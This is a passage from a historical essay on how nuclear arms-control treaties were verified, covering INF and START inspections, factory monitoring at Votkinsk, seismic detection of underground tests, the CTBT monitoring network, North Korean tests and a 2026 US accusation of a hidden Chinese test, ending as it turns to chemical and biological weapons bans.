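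SALT II, signed in 1979, offered partial answers. It counted bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 km, and required them to look different from bombers that were not. The treaty favoured differences related to the aircraft's function, which are harder to fake than painted markings. The United States added rounded fairings where the wings of its converted B-52G bombers met the fuselage. The treaty also limited each bomber of an existing type to 20 such missiles, but this could not be checked by satellite because the missiles could be hidden inside the bomb bay.

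A protocol postponed the harder cases by barring both sides, until the end of 1981, from deploying mobile ICBM launchers or long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea. The United States had no such cruise missiles ready to deploy by then, so the ban constrained it little.

The Soviet Union was further ahead with mobile missiles. One ICBM, which Americans called the SS-16, could be based on trucks. The SS-20, which entered service in 1976, consisted of the SS-16's first two stages. It carried three warheads about 5,000 km, just short of the range at which SALT II began to count a missile. American officials worried that Soviet crews could turn SS-20s into ICBMs by adding the third stage. The treaty therefore barred the Soviet Union from producing, testing or deploying the SS-16, and from making its third stage. Satellite cameras could not show what a factory made indoors. In 1984 the Reagan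 administration reported a probable violation involving SS-16s at the Plesetsk test range.

In 1985 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-25, a road-mobile ICBM with one warhead and a first stage much like the SS-20's. Satellite photographs alone would not be enough to verify a treaty that banned the SS-20 and allowed the SS-25.

### The INF Treaty and its inspectors

In 1979 NATO responded to the new Soviet missiles with what the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* calls a "dual-track" decision. It would accept new American missiles in Europe while the United States tried to negotiate limits on both sides' weapons. The American missiles began to arrive late in 1983. On 8 December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles,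 nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km.

A total ban was easier to check than a limit because a photograph of a single missile could prove a violation. Under a limit of 100 missiles per side, analysts would have had to find 101. The ban also removed the need to tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones.

The United States still wanted inspectors. Two years before the signing, Reagan had reported that the Soviet Union had broken SALT II, the ABM Treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty and several other agreements. Schneider (2026), in *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty*, cites this report as evidence of a "very bad record". After making that report, Reagan's administration could hardly have asked the Senate to approve a ban that only satellites would check.

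*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, describes how the system worked. The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them. From 1 July 1988 each had 60 days to send ten-person teams to the listed sites for baseline inspections. The Soviet Union listed 130 sites and the United States 31, with most of the American sites in Western Europe. Teams entered through agreed airports, and escorts from the host country stayed with them throughout.

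After the baseline count, each side could make short-notice visits to check that no missiles had returned. The quota was 20 a year for the first three years, the same number of inspections the United States had sought for underground tests in 1960. Inspectors could visit only declared sites, so each side still needed satellites to look for missiles elsewhere.

Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed:

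| Missile | Number | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Pershing II (US) | 234 | Burning the rocket motors, then crushing the casings |
| Pershing IA (US) | 169 | Burning the rocket motors, then crushing the casings |
| Ground-launched cruise missile (US) | 443 | Cutting |
| SS-20 (USSR) | 654 | Explosives, except for 72 that crews launched |
| Other Soviet types | 1,192 | Explosives, cutting or crushing |

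The totals were 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles. Each side had 18 months to destroy its shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the rest. Negotiators also had to prevent either side from gaining an advantage during the reductions, because an SS-20 carried three warheads and a Pershing II carried one. By the 29th month, neither side could keep launchers for more than 171 warheads, or 57 SS-20 launchers for the Soviet Union.

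The inspectors compared what they saw with the declared data. At an air base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors found that some cruise missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than those in the official photographs. They asked about the difference and recorded it in their report without alleging a violation.

The treaty let each country remove the nuclear device and guidance parts before it destroyed a missile. Each country therefore kept its nuclear material, and no inspector watched a warhead being destroyed.

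### At the factory gate

The treaty also banned production of the missiles. A plant at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 km north-east of Moscow, had made the SS-20s and was still assembling SS-25s, which it sent out by rail in sealed canisters. The canisters for the two missiles were similar in size and weight. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart if they could detect the 20-centimetre difference through a closed canister.

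Up to 30 Americans lived outside the plant and watched its gates day and night, an arrangement that could last 13 years. They could not go inside. They patrolled a 4.7 km perimeter and checked the size of every vehicle that came out. Vehicles too small to hold a banned missile could leave without further inspection. A railcar large enough to hold one was supposed to pass through an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the missile's second stage. Eight times a year, the Americans could also choose a canister and have it opened.

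Opening some of the canisters would have been a modest deterrent by itself. If a factory sent out 80 canisters in a year and hid SS-20s in four of them, inspectors who opened eight at random would have about a 35 per cent chance of finding at least one. X-raying every canister should reveal all four.

The Soviet Union got the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the site each week. Soviet inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether a load could contain the missile's first stage, and chose not to install an X-ray machine.

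CargoScan was not ready when the inspectors arrived in July 1988, and for the first 20 months they relied on outside measurements and opened canisters. By January 1990 American engineers had installed and tested it, but Soviet officials raised objections about X-ray safety, operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. On 1 March the Americans asked to scan a missile railcar, and the Soviets refused. The car stayed under American observation until 9 March, when plant officials moved it out. They opened its canister for inspection, but two more cars left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Specialists from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk agreeing on new procedures, and the machine was working by the end of March.

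### Why Moscow let inspectors in

In 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three inspections a year. The first agreement to reverse this policy was the Stockholm Document, which covered military exercises rather than missiles. The Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other states signed it in September 1986. It let four-person teams of officers inspect large exercises at short notice, and the host had no right to refuse. Harahan notes that the signatories carried out only five such inspections in 1987, but the Soviet government had accepted the principle of on-site inspection in an arrangement that needed no new sensor.

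Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to reduce military spending and to remove the Pershing IIs, which could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes. He also wanted greater openness at home, which weakened the old Soviet objection that all inspection was espionage. American negotiators had proposed a right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere, but when the Soviet side showed that it might agree, American agencies did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right at their secret facilities. Washington dropped the demand, which it no longer thought essential once both sides had agreed to a total ban.

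Technology still shaped what the two sides could agree to. *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* (Toivanen, 2017), a study of the INF Treaty for the Livermore laboratory, found that researchers had developed the treaty's verification methods before negotiators raised the subject. This preparation mattered, but only after a "period of latency" that ended when politics changed. The Votkinsk episode supports this finding, but it also shows that a method can be well understood years before a machine is working at the site.

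The political change seems to have mattered more than new technology. Inspectors did most of their work with tape measures, scales and cameras, which were available in 1963. X-ray imaging solved a narrower problem. Without it, the Soviet Union might have had to open every SS-25 canister or stop making the missile. Waiting for the politics to change before starting the research would probably have delayed the imaging further.

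### START and the missiles that could keep moving

INF inspectors had only to confirm that there were no banned missiles. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, so its inspectors had to check how many each side had. Mayhew and colleagues report that START's inspection protocol ran to 74 pages.

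For road-mobile ICBMs, negotiators combined restrictions on where the missiles could be based with a record of every missile made. Each group of up to ten launchers had a home area of no more than five square kilometres. The launchers could leave it for patrols, exercises and maintenance under agreed rules, so they remained hard to attack. Up to seven times a year, each side could name a base and require the other to display its launchers and open their garage roofs within 12 hours so that satellites could count them. Every mobile missile carried a unique identification number.

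Monitors at the factory gates made the record possible. If a country declared 300 mobile missiles, made 40 more and destroyed 25, it should have 315. Inspectors did not have to find all 315 at once, because a single missile with no number or the wrong one would be evidence of cheating. If 30 illegal missiles were mixed in with 300 legal ones, checking 20 at random would find at least one about 85 per cent of the time. A government could avoid this check by keeping the illegal missiles in a secret depot, but it would first have to get them past the monitors at the gate or build a second factory.

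START assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, much as SALT II had done, and added inspections. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could choose a missile and look at its front end to check that it carried no more re-entry vehicles than that number. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the shapes underneath.

### Cruise missiles at sea

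START contained no binding limit on sea-launched cruise missiles. The Soviet Union wanted one, but the United States had more to lose from it. Inspectors would have had to board warships and submarines to tell nuclear Tomahawks from conventional ones, and the US Navy had a policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons. The two governments settled for political declarations outside the treaty, with no inspection of ships. Each year, each government would announce how many nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 km it planned to deploy, up to a maximum of 880.

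Scientists had tried to show that ships could be checked. On 5 July 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences took radiation detectors to the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea near Yalta. One of the ship's launch tubes held a cruise missile with a live nuclear warhead.

The plutonium and uranium in a warhead emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and plutonium also emits neutrons. The American team placed a germanium detector, which sorts gamma rays by energy, close to the launch tube. It identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which showed that the missile was nuclear without anyone opening the tube. A Soviet team flew neutron detectors past the ship in a helicopter and detected the warhead from several tens of metres away.

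These ranges were short because radiation spreads out as it travels. A detector that registers 100 neutrons a second from a warhead 10 metres away would register about one a second from 100 metres, or fewer because air absorbs some, while the natural background would stay the same. Satellites therefore cannot detect a warhead this way.

The experiment also tested an easy case, because the scientists knew which tube held the warhead and the tube was on deck. They did not have to search a whole ship, detect a warhead through thick shielding or the water around a submarine, or distinguish one warhead from several close together. Finding no warhead in a launch tube would not rule out warheads stored below or fitted later. The Soviet hosts also had an interest in the result, since they wanted limits on American missiles. The experiment showed that inspectors on board could confirm a warhead where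 they already suspected one, which is much less than a treaty limit would have required.

The problem then shrank for political reasons. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would remove tactical nuclear weapons, including sea-launched cruise missiles, from their ships. These promises went further than the limit of 880 but included no verification.

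### The end of the inspections

The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. After that, as RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* points out, the parties had only their own sensors and a commission that could not inspect. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned ground-launched cruise missile. American officials said that Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships, and at shorter range from a mobile launcher. Together, they said, the tests proved an illegal capability. Russia denied this and displayed a canister, but a missile's range cannot be determined from its canister. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

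START expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, entered into force in 2011 and limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. It dropped the permanent factory monitors, which weakened the count of mobile missiles, although Russia still had to report when a new missile left the plant. The sides still exchanged telemetry on up to five launches a year, and the new treaty did not limit the missile characteristics that telemetry had helped to check. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* quotes the former official John Bolton complaining that the United States had lost on-site inspections, telemetry exchanges and production monitoring. Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, expected the treaty's more focused methods to provide the same high confidence as under START.

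New START improved the warhead count by moving away from what the Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* calls "a pure attribution approach". Each side reported the number of warheads actually on each missile, and inspectors checked a sample in up to 18 inspections a year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Type One inspections covered bases with deployed weapons, and at each one the team could count the warheads on a single missile. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner declared, ten such inspections a year would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them within a year, and 88 per cent within two.

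Verification under New START still had gaps. Each bomber counted as carrying one warhead, however many it could hold, and nobody checked warheads in storage. Once Russia learned which base inspectors had chosen, it had an hour to stop all movement there. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) reports that this was often long enough to drive mobile launchers out. American auditors warned in 2023 that more intrusive verification technology would not be ready for a treaty that directly followed New START, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA won’t have tech to verify Russian nuke forces in time* (2023).

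The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and never resumed them. (Morić and Korda give the year as 2021.) In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation and accused the West of seeking his country's strategic defeat while asking to visit its nuclear sites. He was repeating the old Soviet objection that inspectors are spies, after more than thirty years of inspections.

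Without inspectors, American officials could still rule out hundreds of extra Russian warheads, but not a handful. In January 2025 the State Department reported "high confidence" that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the same assessment's statement that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024.

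### Inspections without inspectors

Morić and Korda published their proposal for the Federation of American Scientists in November 2025, three months before New START was due to expire. They accept that Russia will not readmit inspectors soon, and suggest "cooperative technical means", in which each side makes its weapons easier for the other to observe by satellite. Crews would open a silo or submarine hatch chosen by the other side when its satellite was overhead. They would also uncover the front of a missile so that the other side could count the re-entry vehicles in satellite images, and paint codes on mobile launchers. The idea has a precedent in START's open garage roofs, though they take SALT II as their main model.

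Some satellite monitoring looks practical. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading a Russian SS-18 into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites that pass more often than that should detect the loading. Radar satellites can work at night and through cloud. Analysts can detect disturbed ground by comparing radar echoes from two passes, so Morić and Korda suggest laying metal chains across the roads to warhead stores, where passing trucks would move them.

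Other parts need sharper images than companies now sell. The best ordinary commercial images have a resolution of about 30 cm. The fins that mark a nuclear-capable B-52 are about that long, so each would fill a single pixel. An American spy satellite photograph that President Trump posted in 2019 had a resolution of about 10 cm, which might be enough to tell a loaded silo from an empty one, unless the silo held a decoy.

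Satellites could not tell a nuclear warhead from a dummy, so the count would give only an upper limit on the nuclear warheads carried by the missiles on display. Morić and Korda claim both that their system could match the transparency of New START and that it would at first be less likely to detect cheating. The second claim is more convincing, because their system would work best against a large build-up, which American intelligence could already detect without Russian help, and would do little to reduce doubt about small violations.

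The proposal would still require some agreement from Russia. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after it expired, without verification, and Trump said this sounded like a good idea. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Mayhew and colleagues wrote that April that nothing had replaced it. When Morić and Korda wrote, the two countries were still warning each other of ballistic missile launches under a more modest 1988 agreement that had outlasted the inspections.

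## Detecting underground tests after the partial ban, 1963–2026

The 1963 treaty left the nuclear powers free to test underground. That same year, seismologists began publishing a method for distinguishing those tests from earthquakes that was more reliable than first motion.

### Comparing two kinds of wave

P-waves are body waves, which travel through the Earth's deep interior and reach distant stations as vibrations of roughly one cycle a second. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface, with about 20 seconds between crests. Seismologists calculate a separate magnitude from each kind of wave and compare the two.

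An explosion pushes outwards from a small space for a fraction of a second, so much of its seismic energy goes into short, sharp P-waves. An earthquake spreads more slowly along a fault that may be kilometres long, so it can produce much stronger surface waves than an explosion with equal P-waves.

Richards and Zavales describe the early evidence. In 1963 James Brune and colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions, and found that most of the earthquakes made surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than any explosion with short-period waves of the same size. The seismologists Liebermann and Pomeroy studied an explosion in the Aleutian Islands that had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9. An earthquake with P-waves of the same size would have had a surface-wave magnitude of about 6.1, meaning its surface waves would have been about 160 times larger ($10^{2.2}$). They then compared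 surface waves with P-waves to identify two events in southern Algeria as nuclear tests.

In Nevada the average gap was smaller, about 0.8 units of magnitude, or a factor of six. But data from 1971, unpublished for several years, showed that the method worked there below magnitude 4 and that the two groups stayed separate as the events got smaller. The remaining difficulty was detecting the faint surface waves of small explosions.

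Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had the capability Washington wanted in 1963. The standard network's records were good enough to apply the comparison worldwide down to magnitude 4.5, below the 4.75 threshold of the ban proposed in 1960. Lynn Sykes and colleagues found that 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more were obviously earthquakes, because they were more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out to sea, and seismologists could identify the rest with the comparison.

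The claim needs some qualification. The network would have needed more stations to detect events in Eurasia, and the American draft of August 1962 had already dropped the 4.75 threshold, so an official who wanted to catch every 1 kt test would not have been satisfied. Even so, the sensors came about ten years after the first contained underground test, and a treaty banning such tests came nearly forty years after it.

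### Why the ban had to wait

Few people were demanding a ban by the time the method was ready. The National Academies explain that the 1963 treaty had removed the public's main grievance, fallout, and that for the next 14 years governments made little serious effort to ban all tests. Countries without nuclear weapons did complain, because the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty had committed the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race.

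President Nixon and Brezhnev returned to limiting underground tests in 1974 for reasons that had little to do with seismology. SALT II would not be ready for their summit that summer, and Nixon, weakened by the Watergate scandal, wanted to show that he still controlled foreign policy. On 3 July they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kt, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody doubted that distant stations could detect explosions of that size. The high limit also avoided any argument over inspections and was acceptable to the weapons laboratories.

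In the autumn of 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began to negotiate a total ban, and they resolved many of the disputes that had kept Kennedy and Khrushchev from agreeing on one. The two larger powers each agreed to accept ten sealed automatic stations, where Khrushchev had offered three. The negotiators also dropped the idea of an inspection quota. Any party could request an inspection, and the other would have to agree or explain its refusal. By then a refusal would itself count as evidence, and American officials had concluded that compulsory inspections were overrated because a government that had cheated would never let the inspectors in.

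The talks still failed. Britain would not accept ten stations on its much smaller territory. The negotiators never defined a nuclear "explosion", which mattered because laboratories could run useful experiments with yields of a few pounds. President Carter put SALT II first and did not want to alarm the senior officers whose support it needed. The weapons laboratories opposed a ban outright. The entry of Soviet troops into Afghanistan left little hope of agreement, and the talks stopped when Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election.

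American arguments against a ban had also moved away from the difficulty of detecting tests. In the 1960s opponents mostly wanted to develop new weapons, but by the late 1970s they stressed the reliability of old ones. They cited the warhead of the first Polaris submarine missile, whose mechanical safety device began to jam after some years, so that many warheads would have given only a fraction of their yield. Supporters replied that better manufacturing and regular replacement could have solved the problem without nuclear testing. In 1983 the acting head of the American disarmament agency told Congress that the country needed to keep testing to develop, modernise and certify its warheads, an objection that better detection could not have resolved.

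### The dispute over Soviet yields

The 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kt, so monitors had to measure the size of an explosion as well as detect it. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, write that the treaty turned researchers' attention to estimating yield. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the late 1980s, calls detection and identification "easy" at the 150 kt limit and yield estimation "remarkably contentious".

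The difficulty came from differences in the rock beneath the two countries' test sites. The formula given earlier for the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, gives a legal 150 kt explosion a magnitude of about 6.1. The Nevada formula converts the same magnitude to about 470 kt, so an American analyst who ignored the difference would have accused the Soviet Union of testing at about three times the limit.

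American analysts corrected for it but disagreed about how large the correction should be. Because yield rises steeply with magnitude, an error of 0.1 in the correction would make 150 kt look like about 200 kt. In January 1984 Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called any such correction "at best an educated guess", but argued that tests at one place could be compared with each other very accurately and that the pattern at Shagan River, part of the Kazakh site, suggested cheating. But an error in the correction would raise every estimate from that area together, so the pattern could not show whether all the estimates were too high. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed the charges of Soviet violations on a failure to allow properly for geology.

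The negotiators of 1974 had foreseen this. They agreed that each side would hand over geological data and the results of two calibration explosions from each test site, but only when they exchanged ratifications. Ratification then stalled under three presidents. Ford did not want a Senate debate during an election campaign, Carter was protecting SALT II, and Reagan wanted to renegotiate the treaty because of the suspected violations. The United States therefore went without data that might have resolved its suspicions.

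### Instruments on Soviet soil

Private scientists set up seismic monitoring around a test site before the two governments did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group that later helped measure a warhead on the *Slava*, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismometers around the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. That July a team led by American university seismologists set up the first station about 200 km from the site, and two more followed.

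The stations could not settle the argument over yields because the Soviet Union had suspended testing in August 1985 and, when it resumed in February 1987, required the Americans to switch their instruments off during its tests. But the seismologists could measure how quiet the ground was and how well it carried waves from small events. The project also showed that the Soviet Union would admit American scientists with their own equipment, more than a year before it signed the INF Treaty.

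The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, a method that measures yield at the test site rather than from seismic waves recorded far away. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes the method. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the nuclear device. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. This works only if the host country announces the test and lets foreigners in beforehand, so CORRTEX suited verifying a limit on yield but could not have caught secret tests under a total ban.

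In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each government measured one explosion at the other's test site. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used records from distant seismic stations to estimate the yield of the Soviet explosion of 14 September at 113 kt, well under the limit. In 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that allowed both seismic and hydrodynamic measurement, and the treaty took effect that December, sixteen years after Nixon signed it.

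### From an experts' group to the 1996 treaty

The network that now monitors testing grew out of the Group of Scientific Experts, which the disarmament conference in Geneva set up in 1976, on a Swedish proposal, to work out how countries could share seismic data. Its members had no authority to negotiate a ban, so they could keep working whether or not anyone wanted one. They agreed on common formats and procedures, and ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991. A third trial began in January 1995 with many of the stations that the treaty would later adopt. According to the National Research Council, an American research centre, the Center for Seismic Studies, became the prototype for the international data centre.

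By then the Cold War was over, the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and American laboratories were planning to maintain their warheads with computer simulations and smaller experiments. Formal negotiations opened in Geneva in January 1994. The conference could adopt a treaty only by consensus, and India refused, objecting in part that the nuclear powers had not committed to disarm by a fixed date. The talks ended without agreement on 9 August 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026) by the international physicians' group IPPNW. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September.

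President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty two weeks later with the pen Kennedy had used to sign the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected it by 51 to 48, after a debate about verification and the reliability of old warheads.

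### The International Monitoring System

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories.

| Sensor | Stations | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | 50 | Ground motion, sent continuously to Vienna |
| Seismic, auxiliary | 120 | Ground motion, sent when analysts ask for it |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Pressure waves in the air, too low to hear |
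| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

The 170 seismic stations happen to match the number in the Geneva plan of 1960. Richards and Zavales expect the 50 primary stations alone to detect smaller events than the planners of 1960 had hoped to detect with all 170. In Eurasia and North America, the primary stations should detect and locate events down to about magnitude 3.25. For an explosion packed tightly in the hard rock of the Kazakh site,

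$$\log Y = \frac{3.25 - 4.45}{0.75} = -1.6, \qquad Y \approx 0.025 \text{ kt},$$

or about 25 tonnes of TNT. The Nevada formula gives about 150 tonnes. Both formulas come from much larger explosions, so these figures are rough.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the network from Vienna, claims less sensitivity. It says the smallest test the system can identify is about 500 tonnes (CTBTO, 2026). By the Kazakh formula that is magnitude 4.2, nearly a full unit above 3.25. The higher threshold is reasonable because it has to hold worldwide and in all kinds of rock, and because analysts need a stronger signal to identify an event than to detect it. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the designers aimed for 1,000 tonnes, so the system is twice as sensitive as they intended (Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства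 допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*).

The CTBTO collects and analyses the data, but governments judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. A government that suspects a test may ask for an on-site inspection, which 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve. This is a compromise between the two positions of 1958, when the West wanted automatic inspections and the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

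### The North Korean tests

North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected all of them. The first, on 9 October 2006, had a magnitude of about 4.1 and probably a yield of less than 1 kt. More than 20 seismic stations recorded it, although the network was far from complete. The last and largest, on 3 September 2017, had a magnitude of about 6.1.

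Seismic waves can show that an event was an explosion, but not that it was nuclear. To establish that, analysts look for radioactive gases such as xenon-133, which does not react with rock and can seep out through cracks. A station in Canada detected xenon about two weeks after North Korea's first test. The network found none after the second, in 2009, but a station in Japan detected it about 55 days after the third, in February 2013.

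These tests also exposed a weakness in comparing body waves with surface waves. The North Korean explosions made stronger surface waves than expected, and some fell close to the line between explosions and earthquakes. Seismologists had better results from stations within about 1,500 km, where they could compare P-waves with S-waves, which shake the rock from side to side. Explosions usually make weaker S-waves than earthquakes do. The idea was old, but Richards and Zavales report that it became useful only in the 1990s, through careful work on waves recorded at these shorter distances.

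North Korea's tests were fairly easy for the network to detect because the government announced them, held them at one site, and did not appear to muffle them.

### Very small and muffled explosions

The treaty has no lower limit, so it bans a nuclear explosion equal to one tonne of TNT as well as one of a megaton. Floyd accepts that the network's detection threshold will never reach zero. A state could also try to hide a somewhat larger test by conducting it in a cavity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences finding that cavities in harder rock would cut the apparent yield by a factor of only 20 to 40, compared with the 70 recorded in salt in the STERLING test. A 500-tonne test in hard rock might then look like one of 12 to 25 tonnes. According to the same report, a cheating state would have trouble predicting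 the reduction, and so could not be sure of staying hidden.

According to the 2012 report, explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tonnes and 1 kt could help a country improve its designs or prove a compact warhead. At an old test site, monitors can detect explosions smaller than 500 tonnes by matching new signals against stored records of earlier explosions there. Liang cites an estimate by two Livermore researchers that this method might detect explosions of a few tonnes.

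### The American accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a "yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by decoupling. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China denied it, and its ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's statement that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

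Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from around the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, about 720 km away, and that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The CTBTO then said that its system had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below 500 tonnes, and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from this data alone. This is compatible with its first statement, since a system can detect an event without identifying its cause, but the first statement had sounded more as if it cleared China.

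The event's size is consistent with the American claim. By the Kazakh formula, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to an explosion of about 5 tonnes packed tightly in rock. If a cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been roughly 110 to 220 tonnes. But a small chemical blast or a natural tremor could also reach 2.75.

The type of seismic wave supports the charge slightly more. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, found that the P-waves were strong relative to the S-waves, as they would be in an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern at a single station, and said it could "not confirm or refute" a test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in satellite images, though a small one in a deep cavity might leave no visible trace. PISM's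 *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish research institute, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge. The United States may hold evidence that it has not released, but the evidence it has published would justify only an inspection, not a conclusion that China conducted a test.

The accusation had a political purpose. In October 2025 President Trump had said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China. China called the charge a pretext. The two countries may also disagree about what the treaty forbids. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, told NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that the treaty does not define an explosion, and that China and Russia may think it allows small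 chain reactions. Liang writes that all the negotiating parties understood it to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction. Under either reading, seismographs cannot establish whether a country broke the ban if the yield was only a few kilograms.

Inspectors could look for gas, disturbed ground and a cavity, but they have no right to visit a site until the treaty is in force. According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a short guide to the treaty, 188 countries have signed it and 179 have ratified, but nine of the 44 ratifications required for it to take effect are missing. The United States and China, the accuser and the accused in the Lop Nur case, have signed but not ratified, as have Egypt, Israel and Iran. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, though it still runs its 32 facilities in the network and sends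 the data to Vienna.

In the autumn of 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, with planted evidence and a team playing the suspected state. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the experiment imitated a decoupled test of the kind the United States accuses China of hiding.

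## Chemical and biological weapons, and studies that compare many treaties

Armies used poison gas on a large scale thirty years before the first atomic bomb, and governments have gone further in banning chemical and biological weapons than nuclear ones. They banned biological weapons, the hardest of all to monitor, twenty-one years before they banned the possession of chemical ones. This order suggests that sensors don't determine the pace of arms control, since chemical weapons are easier to monitor and would otherwise have been banned first.

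### Bans on gas and germs

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but let states make and store them. It restricted only the most observable activity, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*, a study of how a technology's civilian uses affect attempts to limit its military uses. The victims of a gas attack know about it at once. Even so, Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. Other governments had the evidence but did little.

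The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, making and storing biological weapons, but provided for no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The convention allows work on dangerous microbes for medicine and defence, so whether a laboratory breaks the ban depends on its purpose. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can grow the same bacteria in the same kind of tanks. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. Its leaders had nuclear weapons and saw little military value in biological ones, so they risked little by accepting a ban they could not verify.

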